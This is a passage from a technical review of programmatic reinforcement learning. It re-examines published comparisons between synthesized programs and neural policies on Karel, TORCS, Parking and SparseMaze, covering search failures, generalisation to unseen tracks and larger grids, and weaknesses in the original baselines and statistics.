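|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 12 × 12 | Reach a marker on a staircase | 1 on arrival, −1 for leaving the stairs |
| Maze | 8 × 8 | Reach a marker in a random maze | 1 on arrival |
| FourCorners | 12 × 12 | Put a marker in each corner | Share of corners marked, or 0 if any marker is misplaced |
| TopOff | 12 × 12 | Add a marker to each marker in the bottom row | Length of the row handled correctly before the first mistake, plus a bonus for finishing at its end |
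| Harvester | 8 × 8 | Pick up a marker from every square | Share of markers collected |
| CleanHouse | 14 × 22 | Pick up ten markers along the walls of several rooms | Share of markers collected |

The following program solves FourCorners when the robot starts in the bottom row facing east:

```
REPEAT 4:
    WHILE frontIsClear:
        move
    putMarker
    turnLeft
```

The grid is ten squares wide inside the walls. Suppose the robot starts in the fourth column. The inner loop moves it six squares to the bottom right corner, where `frontIsClear` becomes false. The robot puts down a marker and turns left to face north. On the second pass it moves nine squares to the top right corner and marks it. It marks the top left corner on the third pass and the bottom left on the fourth. The return is 4/4 = 1 after 41 actions. The program does not depend on the width of the grid.

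### LEAPS: turning programs into points

Trivedi and colleagues' method, LEAPS, first builds a continuous space in which each point stands for a program, and then searches that space numerically.

To build the space, they generated 50,000 random programs from the grammar, without reference to any task, and used 35,000 of them to train a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder maps each program to a probability distribution over vectors of 256 numbers, and the decoder turns a vector back into a program. Training penalises distributions that stray far from a standard bell curve, which discourages empty regions between the known programs, where a vector would decode to nonsense.

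Two further training objectives concern behaviour. One rewards the decoder for writing a program that acts like the original, even if its text differs. The reward is

R = (number of actions before the two programs first differ) / (length of the longer action sequence)

If the longer sequence has ten actions and the first six agree, R is 0.6. The other objective trains a third network to predict the original program's actions from its vector and the state of the grid. Both objectives are meant to give programs with similar behaviour nearby vectors.

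The search uses the cross-entropy method. In FourCorners, for example, LEAPS draws 64 vectors around a central point, decodes them into programs, and runs the programs from random starting positions. It then takes a weighted average of the vectors that produced the best 20 per cent of programs, makes that average the new centre, and repeats. A search lasts up to 1,000 rounds of 16 to 64 programs, depending on the task, so it evaluates at most 64,000 programs.

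### LEAPS against the networks

The main neural baseline was a convolutional network, a type suited to grids and images. It received the full grid and was trained with PPO. A recurrent network, which has memory, received only Karel's sensor readings. Trivedi and colleagues also tried a fully convolutional network that accepts grids of any size, a recurrent network pretrained on another Karel task, and two hierarchical networks that chose among learned sequences of actions. The table gives mean returns over five seeds, with standard deviations in brackets.

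| Policy | Harvester | CleanHouse | TopOff | FourCorners | Maze | StairClimber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAPS program | 0.45 (0.28) | 0.18 (0.14) | 0.81 (0.07) | 0.45 (0.40) | 1.00 (0.00) | 1.00 (0.00) |
| Convolutional, full grid | 0.90 (0.10) | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.32 (0.07) | 0.29 (0.05) | 1.00 (0.00) | 1.00 (0.00) |
| Fully convolutional, full grid | 0.46 (0.16) | – | 0.28 (0.12) | 0.20 (0.34) | 0.97 (0.03) | 1.00 (0.00) |
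| Recurrent, sensors | 0.32 (0.18) | 0.01 (0.02) | 0.63 (0.23) | 0.36 (0.44) | 1.00 (0.00) | 0.13 (0.29) |
| Recurrent, sensors, pretrained | 0.16 (0.18) | 0.01 (0.02) | 0.17 (0.11) | 0.05 (0.10) | 1.00 (0.00) | 0.00 (0.00) |
| Hierarchical, full grid | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.01 (0.00) | 0.17 (0.11) | 0.01 (0.00) | 0.62 (0.05) | −0.51 (0.17) |
| Hierarchical, sensors | −0.03 (0.02) | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.19 (0.12) | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.56 (0.03) | −0.05 (0.07) |

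LEAPS has the highest mean return, or shares it, on every task except Harvester, but some of these leads mean little. On FourCorners, the returns of both LEAPS and the recurrent network varied so much between seeds that a difference of 0.09 could easily be chance. On CleanHouse, LEAPS collected fewer than two of the ten markers on average. TopOff is stronger evidence for LEAPS, which led the recurrent network by 0.18 and the convolutional one by 0.49.

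On Harvester, the convolutional network scored twice as much as LEAPS, a large difference compared with the variation between seeds. But the convolutional network observed every remaining marker. The recurrent network, which had the same sensors as the program, scored 0.32, lower than LEAPS. Whether LEAPS or the network scores higher on Harvester therefore depends on what the network observes. Observing the full grid did not always help, since the recurrent network did better than the convolutional one on TopOff.

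The networks had search failures of their own. FourCorners needs only three reactions when the robot starts in the bottom row facing east: move if the way ahead is clear, put down a marker if it is blocked and the square has none, and otherwise turn left. A network with Karel's sensors can easily represent that rule, yet PPO averaged 0.36. Poor tuning of the usual settings is an unlikely explanation, because Trivedi and colleagues tried 72 combinations for each task and reported the best. (A later section covers what happens when PPO also receives its previous action.)

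### Better programs were a few edits away

Trivedi and colleagues also wrote programs by hand, in the same DSL, that solve all six tasks. The return of the best program in the language is therefore known to be 1.00, and the Harvester gap splits as follows:

0.90 − 0.45 = (0.90 − 1.00) + (1.00 − 0.45) = −0.10 + 0.55

The language could beat the network by 0.10, and the search lost 0.55.

The programs LEAPS found for Harvester help explain the loss. The median program of the five seeds was a long list of moves and pick-ups with no loops, and it scored 0.47 by collecting 17 of the 36 markers. Without loops, the length limit allows only about 40 actions, which can collect about 20 markers. The hand-written solution uses loops, but it is longer and more complex than most of the random programs used to train the autoencoder.

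In another experiment, three people who knew how to program but had never seen Karel tried to repair LEAPS's median programs, with half an hour for each. The FourCorners program spun on the spot more than thirty times and placed one marker, for a return of 0.25. One participant wrapped its last steps in two loops and added a `move`. These three edits raised the return to 1.

| Task | LEAPS program | After up to 3 edits | After up to 5 edits |
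|---|---|---|---|
| TopOff | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| FourCorners | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Harvester | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The edited scores are averages over the three people. With five edits, the Harvester programs nearly matched the convolutional network.

### HPRL: stringing programs together

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Programmatic Reinforcement Learning via Learning to Compose Programs*, kept the idea of a program space but trained and used it differently. They generated a million random programs and filtered out pointless ones, such as those that turn left and then immediately right. Retraining LEAPS on this collection, without changing the language or the kind of search, raised its Harvester score from 0.45 to 0.82.

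HPRL adds a network called the meta-policy, which takes the grid as input and selects a point in the program space. Karel runs the program decoded from that point for up to 100 actions. The meta-policy then receives the reward and the new state, and selects another program. Five such programs in a row form the final policy. Because each of the five gets its own reward, training can credit the ones that helped, whereas LEAPS gets one reward for a whole program.

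HPRL scored 1.00 on all six tasks in all five seeds, but this is weaker evidence about programs than it appears. HPRL's programs combine five pieces of up to 40 symbols each, so they can be much longer than any LEAPS could produce. The meta-policy also takes the whole grid as input before choosing each piece, so different starting grids can lead to different programs, and the network may be responsible for part of the score.

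Liu and colleagues also tested programs drawn at random from their program space. The best of 1,000 solved both StairClimber and Maze, so ties on those two tasks are weak evidence of how good any method is. On CleanHouse, the best random program scored 0.05.

With the original tasks solved, they added four harder ones, all on 8 × 8 grids:

- In DoorKey, the robot picks up a marker in one room to open a door (0.5), then puts a marker on a target in the next room (another 0.5).
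- In OneStroke, it must visit every square once, and each visited square becomes a wall.
- In Seeder, it must put one marker on every square.
- In Snake, it collects up to 20 markers one at a time while its body grows behind it, and hitting the body ends the episode.

HPRL reached only 0.50 on DoorKey and 0.28 on Snake.

### Hill climbing on program text

Carvalho and colleagues then searched without the learned space, using the hill climbing described in the first section to edit programs directly. They kept LEAPS's language and size limits. Over 32 seeds, with up to a million programs per run, the method scored 1.00 on all six original tasks, so the longer programs that HPRL allowed were not needed to reach that score.

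It also did better on the harder set. The last column of this table belongs to the language-model method discussed below.

| Task | LEAPS | LEAPS, retrained | HPRL | Hill climbing | GPT-4's best program, before search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| FourCorners | 0.45 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.81 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
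| CleanHouse | 0.18 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Harvester | 0.45 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| DoorKey | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| OneStroke | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Seeder | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Snake | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.09 |

On the original six tasks, LEAPS was held back mainly by its search rather than its learned space. Carvalho and colleagues also searched LEAPS's kind of space with a method that keeps the 16 best programs at each step instead of averaging them into one point, and it too scored 1.00 on all six tasks. However, this search could try up to a million programs, at least 15 times LEAPS's limit.

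On DoorKey, this second search stayed at 0.50. To check whether the learned space contained a better program, Carvalho and colleagues took a program that hill climbing had found, encoded it as a vector and searched from there. They reached a program that scored 0.72, while none of 10,000 climbs from random points in the space had got past 0.5. Across tasks, climbs that edited program text were at least as likely to reach a given return as climbs in the learned space, and often much more likely.

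Even hill climbing did not always find the best programs. Its best runs on DoorKey and Snake found programs that scored 1.0, but its average returns were 0.84 and 0.65, so search failures lowered the averages by at least 0.16 and 0.35, respectively.

Two details slightly inflate these scores. The search appears to have used the same 16 starting states to choose and score programs, so some programs may have fitted those states by luck. The scoring of TopOff also became more lenient. Carvalho and colleagues counted the share of markers topped off, whereas LEAPS's version stopped counting at the first mistake. The scoring rules for Harvester and CleanHouse didn't change, so those tasks give the clearest comparison over time.

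### LLM-GS: starting from a language model's guess

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search*, changed where the search starts. Their method, LLM-GS, gives GPT-4 a plain-English description of Karel and the task. GPT-4 writes short Python programs, and a converter translates them into the DSL. If none of them solves the task, hill climbing starts from the best one.

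For DoorKey, one of GPT-4's programs contains this loop:

```
WHILE noMarkersPresent:
    IFELSE frontIsClear:
        move
    ELSE:
        turnLeft
```

The program runs the loop to find the key, picks it up, runs the loop again to find the target, and puts down a marker. This plan is correct, but the navigation is poor because the robot walks to a wall and then only circles the room along its edges. The first room is three squares wide and six long, so four of its 18 squares touch no wall. If the key is on one of those four and the robot doesn't cross it on the way to the first wall, the robot circles until time runs out.

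Hill climbing can repair that kind of fault. LLM-GS tests few variants per step at first and more as the search goes on, because a good first guess may need only a small change. With n programs evaluated so far out of a limit of N, the number of variants k follows

log₂ k = (1 − r) · log₂ 32 + r · log₂ 2048

where r rises from 0 to 1 along a sine curve in log n / log N. After 1,000 of a million programs, r is 0.5 and k is 256. The exact shape seems unimportant, since eight versions of the schedule performed about equally well.

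LLM-GS solved all six original tasks. On DoorKey it converged after about 500,000 programs, while plain hill climbing had not converged after a million. Asking GPT-4 to revise its own programs worked less well. Over five rounds of 32 programs, almost all the improvement came in the first two rounds.

As the table shows, GPT-4's programs scored 0.95 on Harvester before any search, while LEAPS scored 0.45. But GPT-4 may have seen published solutions to the original tasks. Liu and colleagues questioned the model about them and also invented two new tasks, on which LLM-GS still needed fewer programs than hill climbing. Memory probably doesn't explain the whole advantage, but GPT-4 also received a written explanation of each task, which no network in the Karel comparisons did.

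GPT-4's first programs scored 0.29 on CleanHouse and 0.09 on Snake. On CleanHouse, the search later found a perfect program in the same language, so the low first score again did not mean that the language was too small to express a good policy.

### The networks stayed in 2021

The programs' returns rose over three years, while the reported neural scores did not change. In the HPRL paper, Liu and colleagues say they reproduced their baseline results with the LEAPS code. Yet all 12 means and 12 standard deviations for the convolutional and recurrent networks match the 2021 figures to two decimal places. Independent retraining would almost certainly have changed some of them, so the numbers were probably copied. The HPRL paper also gives a grid size of 8 × 8 for StairClimber, FourCorners and TopOff, which were 12 × 12 in 2021. If that is correct, the networks and HPRL were tested on grids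 of different sizes on these tasks.

Carvalho and colleagues did not test a neural policy because, they argued, the 2021 results had already shown that these tasks are hard for neural networks. The LLM-GS experiments had no plain neural baseline either.

On Harvester the gap therefore moved from +0.45 to −0.10 without any change in the network's score of 0.90. The training budgets moved apart as well:

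| Method | Most training allowed per run |
|---|---|
| PPO networks | 2 million actions |
| LEAPS | 64,000 programs |
| HPRL | 25 million choices by the meta-policy, each followed by up to 100 actions |
| Hill climbing | 1 million programs, each from 16 starting states |
| LLM-GS | 1 million programs, each from 32 starting states |

A full hill-climbing run covers 16 million episodes, which is at least eight times PPO's budget even if each episode lasts only one action. Runs that solve a task stop early, so the difference on the original six tasks may be much smaller. But nobody gave PPO a comparable budget to see whether its Harvester score would also reach 1.00.

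These limitations do not weaken the conclusion about search, which comes from comparing programs with other programs. LEAPS scored low on FourCorners, CleanHouse and Harvester because its search missed perfect programs in its own language. The claim that programs outperform networks on Karel is much less secure, because it compares program searches from 2023 and 2024 with networks from 2021. These studies report no return for an ordinary neural policy on DoorKey, OneStroke, Seeder or Snake, so they cannot show how the returns of programs and networks differ on those tasks.

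## Unseen tracks and larger grids: a reported advantage of programs, measured again

The comparisons so far have mostly scored each policy on the kind of task it trained on. Out-of-distribution (OOD) tests run the policy on a new race track or a much larger grid, and researchers long regarded programs as better at these tests. Carvalho and colleagues opened their 2024 paper with this view and attributed the advantage to the inductive bias of the language, meaning the kinds of policy its grammar makes easy to write. One of them, Levi Lelis, later helped repeat three of the main experiments. In two of the three, most of the advantage disappeared when the team changed how it trained the networks.

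### Four unseen tracks

In an early test of this kind in 2018, Verma and colleagues ran the NDPS program and the DDPG network from each of their two training tracks on two new tracks of similar difficulty.

| Trained on | Unseen track | NDPS program, lap time | DDPG network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 | CG track 2 | 100.57 s | crashed after 1,608 m |
| CG-Speedway-1 | E-Road | 111.59 s | crashed after 1,902 m |
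| Aalborg | Alpine-2 | 196.68 s | crashed after 1,688 m |
| Aalborg | Ruudskogen | 199.77 s | crashed after 3,232 m |

The programs finished on all four tracks, while the networks finished on none. On Ruudskogen, which is 3,274 metres long, the network crashed only 42 metres before the end of its first lap.

Slow driving may explain much of the programs' success. The Aalborg program holds nearly the same engine speed everywhere. Its average speed, calculated as track length divided by lap time, was 59 km/h on Aalborg, 59 km/h on Ruudskogen and 69 km/h on Alpine-2. The network averaged 85 km/h on Aalborg. A car that takes every bend at a modest speed will also get round most new bends, as long as they are not much sharper.

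These results also appear to come from only three seeds per track. Even if all three programs finished, the true success rate could be as low as 37 per cent, since a rate that low would still produce three successes one time in twenty.

### Twenty pairs of tracks

Verma and colleagues tested this more fully in their 2019 experiments with PROPEL. They trained policies on each of five tracks, with 25 seeds each, and ran them on the other four. Each entry below gives the median lap times in seconds for PROPEL's PID programs, PROPEL's trees and the DDPG networks, in that order. "Crash" means that more than half of the seeds failed to complete a lap.

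| Trained on | G-Track | E-Road | Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Alpine-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | – | 124 / 95 / crash | all crash | all crash | all crash |
| E-Road | 102 / 84 / 92 | – | all crash | all crash | all crash |
| Aalborg | 201 / 111 / 91 | 228 / crash / crash | – | 217 / crash / crash | all crash |
| Ruudskogen | 131 / 154 / crash | 135 / crash / crash | all crash | – | all crash |
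| Alpine-2 | 222 / crash / crash | 231 / 276 / crash | 184 / crash / crash | all crash | – |

The PID programs have a finite median on 10 of the 20 pairs, the trees on 5 and the networks on 2. Part of this difference is not due to the change of track, since most of the networks trained on Ruudskogen and Alpine-2 could not complete a lap even there. The programs lead by much less on the 12 pairs where the policy was trained on one of the other three tracks. They have a finite median on 5 of these, the trees on 3 and the networks on 2.

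The networks trained on E-Road and those trained on Aalborg both had finite median lap times on G-Track, which means that at least 13 of the 25 networks in each group finished. Only 18 had learned to complete E-Road, and only 15 Aalborg. If the networks that crashed on their own track also crashed on G-Track, at least 72 per cent of the successful E-Road networks and 87 per cent of the successful Aalborg networks transferred. The Aalborg networks lapped G-Track in 91 seconds, while the PID programs from Aalborg took 201.

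No kind of policy transferred reliably from an easy track to a hard one. Most seeds crashed on all six pairs that go from G-Track or E-Road to Aalborg, Ruudskogen or Alpine-2, whether the policy was a PID program, a tree or a network. The 2018 experiments avoided this problem by testing on tracks of comparable difficulty. Even between such tracks, programs did worse in the larger sample. Most of PROPEL's PID programs trained on Aalborg crashed on Alpine-2, which the NDPS program had completed.

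### A reward for caution

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri, Zilles and Lelis published their re-run in June 2025 and revised it for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning as *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*. They suspected that the TORCS networks crashed on new tracks because their reward had taught them to drive too fast for sharp bends. To test this, they kept DDPG and the 29 sensors but added a factor β to the speed term of the reward:

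r = βV cos θ − |V sin θ| − V|d|

As before, V is the car's speed, θ its angle to the track and d its distance from the centre line. The original reward has β = 1, and the cautious one has β = 0.5.

Halving β does more than shrink the reward. Taking V out of each term gives

r = V · (β cos θ − |sin θ| − |d|)

Driving faster raises the reward when the bracket is positive and lowers it when the bracket is negative. Suppose the car points straight along the track, and d is 1 at the edge. Under the original reward (β = 1), driving faster raises the reward all the way to the edge. Under the cautious one (β = 0.5), it does so only in the inner half of the track. A car doing 100 km/h at d = 0.6 would receive 40 per step under the original reward and −10 under the cautious one, so under the cautious reward it does better to slow down until it is closer to the centre. On the centre line, driving faster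 stops raising the reward when the car is at 45 degrees to the track under the original reward, and at about 27 degrees under the cautious one.

The cautious networks that learned their training track took 42 per cent longer per lap than the 2018 networks on CG-Speedway-1 and 31 per cent longer on Aalborg, but most of them could also drive on new tracks.

| Trained on | Networks trained | Learned the training track | Unseen track | Finished it | Share of those that learned | Share of all networks |
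|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 | 30 | 13 | CG track 2 | 10 | 77% | 33% |
| CG-Speedway-1 | 30 | 13 | E-Road | 9 | 69% | 30% |
| Aalborg | 15 | 4 | Alpine-2 | 4 | 100% | 27% |
| Aalborg | 15 | 4 | Ruudskogen | 4 | 100% | 27% |

Rajabpour and colleagues report the share among only the networks that learned to drive, which is reasonable because they wanted to know whether a network that can drive one track can also drive another. Someone who plans to train a single network needs the last column, where the success rate is about one in three or lower. The cautious reward made the successful networks usable on more tracks, but DDPG remained unreliable.

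The samples are again small. Four successes out of four are compatible with a true transfer rate of 47 per cent, and the comparison group has only three networks per track with β = 1, all of which crashed on the new tracks. On CG track 2, 10 of the 13 cautious networks finished. If the reward made no difference, there would be about a 4 per cent chance of this split, which is fairly good evidence that caution helps. Thirty new networks with β = 1 would have been a better control, particularly since some ordinary DDPG networks do seem to transfer, judging by the 2019 results.

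### Would faster programs crash too?

If networks fail on new tracks because they drive fast, the slower speed of programs may explain why they succeed. Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that NDPS and PROPEL programs would also fail on new tracks if the search found programs with higher returns on the training track.

PROPEL's results give this some support. Its trees had faster median laps than its PID programs on all five training tracks but transferred on half as many pairs. For instance, the PID programs trained on Aalborg finished E-Road and Ruudskogen, while the trees trained there crashed on both. But the trees also crashed more often on the three hardest training tracks, so instability rather than speed may explain why they transferred less well.

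Some fast policies transferred well. PROPEL's trees trained on E-Road lapped G-Track in 84 seconds, compared with 102 for the PID programs. Speed alone does not cause a crash, at least on an easy track.

Varying the target engine speed in the NDPS program for Aalborg could settle much of this. That program holds the engine speed at 0.40 or 0.44, while the program for CG-Speedway-1 has the same form with targets of 0.60 and 0.64. One could raise the Aalborg targets step by step, leaving the steering unchanged, and record when the car begins to crash on Alpine-2 and Ruudskogen. If it crashed there before its Aalborg lap time fell to the network's 110 seconds, the conjecture would hold for that program. A better-optimised program might still be both fast and safe if it slowed down for bends, which the language allows.

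### From a small room to a 100 × 100 grid

Trivedi and colleagues ran the corresponding test in Karel, taking policies trained on grids 8 or 12 squares wide and running them, without further training, on grids 100 squares wide. Each entry below gives the mean return on the small grid, then on the large one. The last column comes from the 2025 re-run.

| Task | LEAPS program | Recurrent network | Fully convolutional network | VIPER tree | PPO with last action |
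|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.13 → 0.00 | 1.00 → −0.20 | 0.02 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.04 | 0.97 → 0.01 | 0.69 → 0.10 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| FourCorners | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.36 → 0.37 | 0.20 → 0.00 | 0.40 → 0.40 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.81 → 0.21 | 0.63 → 0.15 | 0.28 → 0.01 | 0.30 → 0.03 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45 → 0.00 | 0.32 → 0.02 | 0.46 → 0.02 | 0.51 → 0.04 | 0.59 → 0.04 |

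The main text of the 2021 paper reports results only for StairClimber and Maze, where LEAPS kept a perfect score and every other method fell to 0.10 or less. An appendix covers the other three tasks, where the programs have little or no advantage. On FourCorners, the recurrent network and the VIPER tree kept their scores, as LEAPS did. LEAPS lost three quarters of its return on TopOff, finishing 0.06 ahead of the recurrent network, and scored 0.00 on Harvester.

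The Harvester result follows from the median program that LEAPS found, which had no loops and collected only 17 markers. A 100 × 100 grid has 98 × 98 = 9,604 squares inside its walls, so collecting 17 markers gives a return of about 0.002. To generalise to larger grids, a policy written as code needs loops that run until some condition is met, and the search had not found them for this task.

Trivedi and colleagues also report scores of about zero on the large grids for the ordinary convolutional network, which received the full grid. A network built for an 8 × 8 input cannot accept a 100 × 100 one, so they trained it again from scratch on the large grid. Its scores therefore show PPO's failure to learn on the large grid rather than a failure to transfer from the small one.

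### One remembered action

For the re-run, Rajabpour and colleagues gave a small network the same four yes-or-no sensor readings as the programs, plus the network's last action. They trained it with PPO on the small grids, using 30 seeds. It scored 1.00 on four tasks at both grid sizes (last column of the table). On the large grids, the return gap on Maze went from 0.04 − 1.00 = −0.96 with the recurrent network to 0 with the small network, and the gap on TopOff went from −0.06 to +0.79.

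A simple maze rule shows why the last action is useful:

```
if right is clear and the last action was not turnRight: turnRight
else if front is clear: move
else: turnLeft
```

Karel follows the wall on its right. Suppose it is heading north along a corridor and reaches an opening to the east. It turns right, and the square it just left is now on its right. Without memory, Karel would find its right side clear, turn right again and walk back the way it came. If it remembers that its last action was a turn, it moves through the opening instead. A program in Karel's language has this memory built in, because `move` can follow `turnRight` on the next line.

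The rule works in a corridor maze of any size, and the network can too. Four yes-or-no readings and five possible last actions allow only 16 × 5 = 80 different inputs, so apart from the first step the policy amounts to a table with 80 rows, and a larger grid adds no new ones. Although the task on a 100 × 100 grid is outside the training distribution, most of the inputs the network receives there also occurred in training. The convolutional networks lacked this advantage because a larger room changes their input completely.

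However, the re-run changed several things at once. The network was smaller and simpler than the recurrent one from 2021. Rajabpour and colleagues also trained on every possible placement of robot and goal in StairClimber, TopOff and FourCorners, and on five random mazes with the goal in every position. They tried 216 combinations of settings, with three seeds each, and chose the one with the best training return. Only four others also transferred perfectly on four of the five tasks. The result shows that a network with these inputs can generalise, but it doesn't show how much the last action contributed. A less thorough search could easily have missed this result.

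The network still did not solve Harvester. With local sensors and its last action as input, it scored 0.59 on the small grid, well below the 0.90 that the convolutional network had reached with the full grid as input. The hill-climbing programs from the last section scored 1.00 on the small grid. Restricting the network's inputs therefore helped on four tasks and apparently hurt on the fifth.

The step limit also restricted returns on the large Harvester test. Episodes ended after 10,000 steps, so if each move and each pick-up takes one step, no policy could collect more than about 5,000 of the 9,604 markers, a return of about 0.52. The network's return of 0.04, or roughly 380 markers, was still far below that.

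### Expressivity and discoverability

*Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* explains these results with the two conditions from the first section. The class of policies must contain one that generalises (expressivity), and training must be able to find it (discoverability). Rajabpour and colleagues argue that the languages in these benchmarks describe much the same policies as the networks, and that the earlier networks could have represented a policy that generalises but training did not find it.

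TORCS fits this account well. The cautious reward did not enlarge the set of policies that a DDPG network could represent, yet it led training to policies that transferred. TORCS also shows that finding a robust policy can take more than optimising the reward well. Both a fast, fragile driver and a slow, robust one can complete the training track, but the original reward favours the fast one, so a training method that maximised it perfectly might never return the robust policy. A policy is therefore discoverable only if something in training favours it over others that score as well or better on the training task. The cautious reward does this for networks. In NDPS, the short PID programs and the limits of the search may have had the same effect by accident.

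The two conditions are hard to check separately. Constructing a policy that generalises, as with the wall-following rule, proves that a class is expressive enough, but a failed search does not prove that it isn't. In Harvester, for example, a program can track its progress through a long sequence of turns and moves, while the 2025 network has a memory of only one action. There may be no good Harvester policy among the 80-row tables the network can represent, or PPO may have missed one. The lay summary of the 2026 version states that both kinds of policy were expressive enough in the cases studied, but a score of 0.59 does not establish this for Harvester.

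Neither Verma and Trivedi nor their co-authors appear to have published a reply.

### Parking: two measures, two winners

Networks did less well on the third benchmark in the re-run, Parking, in which a car must leave a space between two parked cars. Jeevana Priya Inala and colleagues introduced it in 2020 for policies written as state machines, which are programs with a few modes (such as driving forward or backing up) and simple tests for switching between them. The distance between the parked cars is 12.0 to 13.5 units in training and 11.0 to 12.0 in the test, so the test requires more careful manoeuvring.

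Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 state machines and 15 deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate the return of each available action and choose the one with the highest estimate. They ran each policy from 100 starting positions.

| Measure | State machines, training | State machines, test | DQN, training | DQN, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policies that solved all 100 starts | 2 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
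| Average share of starts solved | 26% | 16% | 86% | 18% |

On the test, the state machines lead in the number of perfect policies, while the DQNs have a slightly higher average. Counting perfect policies is a very strict measure, because a policy that succeeds 99 per cent of the time has only a 37 per cent chance of solving 100 starts in a row. The state machines' lead on this measure is also weak evidence. If DQNs were perfect at the state machines' rate of one in fifteen, a sample of 15 DQNs would still contain no perfect policies about 36 per cent of the time.

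The average combines two state machines that solved every test start with 28 that solved only about 10 per cent of them.

Programs look better if we count only policies that learned the training task, as Rajabpour and colleagues did in TORCS. Both state machines that were perfect in training were also perfect on the test, compared with none of the six DQNs that were perfect in training. If the two kinds of policy transferred equally well, a split this extreme would occur about 4 per cent of the time. An engineer who did 30 runs could pick out the two good state machines from their training results alone, but choosing DQNs the same way would have produced only policies that fail some of the tighter starts.

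The abstract of the 2026 version reports that networks can match or exceed programs on OOD tests across TORCS, Karel and Parking. For Parking, the 2025 figures support this only in the average, where the networks lead by two percentage points. The reward may also have limited the DQNs' performance. The original benchmark had only a safety check, so Rajabpour and colleagues wrote a reward that penalizes the car at every step for its distance from the exit. A car in a tight space sometimes has to move away from the exit to make room for a turn, and this reward penalizes that move in the short run.

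### SparseMaze and the missing map

In *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, Rajabpour and colleagues also proposed SparseMaze, a task meant to favour programs. Its corridors are two squares wide instead of one, and the idea is that finding the shortest path requires an explicit memory such as a stack or a queue, which networks struggle to learn.

They produced the program with FunSearch, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a function and a scoring routine keeps the better versions. FunSearch found breadth-first search after 21 rounds with the open-weight model Qwen 2.5-Coder. This textbook algorithm keeps a queue of squares to examine, starting with the robot's own, and adds each square's unvisited neighbours to the end of the queue, so it reaches every square by a shortest route. The neural policy was a network with a GRU, a type of memory unit, trained with PPO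 for 5 million steps.

| Policy | 20 × 20 (training) | 100 × 100 (test) | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch program | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| PPO with a GRU | 0.09 | 0.11 | 30 |

The network reached the goal in about one attempt in ten in both the small maze and the large one. Because it had barely learned the small maze, its score on the large one is almost no evidence of how well it generalises.

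The program also had far more information. Rajabpour and colleagues acknowledge that breadth-first search assumes an agent that can jump around the maze. The algorithm examines squares in order of distance, so the next square in the queue may be at the far end of another corridor, and a real robot would have to travel there. The FunSearch program avoids this because its prompt includes instructions for reading the positions of the walls, the robot and the goal from the simulator. It plans a complete route and then converts it into ordinary moves. The network appears to have received only the local sensor readings and its last action, so it had to explore the maze to find the goal.

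A fair test would give the map to both policies or to neither. Without the map, breadth-first search cannot run as written, and the language model would have to write a program that explores and remembers what it has seen. With the map, the network would have to plan a route instead of searching unknown corridors, though it might still fail on the larger grid.

The task may not need a queue, because the return is 1 for reaching the goal by any route, however long. According to the prompt, a depth-first procedure generates the maze, which normally leaves no loops. In a maze without loops, a robot that keeps a wall on its right eventually passes through every square, even in corridors two squares wide. The three-line rule given earlier would then reach the goal from any start beside a wall on that side, if the step limit allowed it. PPO's low score would then be due to training, because a network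 can easily represent the rule.

Recent work on language models offers some independent evidence that neural networks struggle with longer routes. *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* (Tong et al., 2026) used shortest-path problems to test generalisation to unseen maps and to longer routes separately, whereas SparseMaze combines the two. The models coped well with unseen maps but consistently failed when the routes grew longer. Reinforcement learning made training more stable, but neither it nor extra computation at test time removed this limit. These models are very different from a small GRU policy with four sensors, but the result suggests that a network could still struggle on the 100 × 100 maze after learning the 20 × 20 one.

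## MuJoCo locomotion: trees and programs fitted by distillation or gradients

MuJoCo is a physics simulator for jointed bodies. Researchers often test deep reinforcement learning on its locomotion tasks, in which a simulated body has to run, hop or swim. A Karel policy picks one of five commands, whereas a MuJoCo policy controls up to 17 motors at once, setting each to any value within a range. Well-trained networks are good at these tasks, so programs have a stronger baseline to beat here than on the hardest TORCS tracks, where most of the networks crashed.

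### Six bodies and their rewards

HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d move in a vertical plane. HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner, Hopper is a single leg, and Walker2d is a pair of legs. Ant has four legs and moves in three dimensions, Humanoid has arms and legs, and Swimmer is a chain of three links in a fluid. At every time step, the policy receives readings such as joint angles and velocities, and sets a torque for each motorised joint. An episode lasts at most 1,000 time steps.

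The tasks come in numbered versions that differ in simulator details and sometimes in readings or rewards, so returns from different versions are only roughly comparable. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the sizes below for version 4.

| Task | Readings | Torques | Survival bonus per step | A fall ends the episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | 0 | no |
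| Hopper | 11 | 3 | 1 | yes |
| Walker2d | 17 | 6 | 1 | yes |
| Ant | 27 | 8 | 1 | yes |
| Humanoid | 376 | 17 | 5 | yes |
| Swimmer | 8 | 2 | 0 | no |

The reward at each step has the form

r = forward speed + survival bonus − c · (sum of the squared torques)

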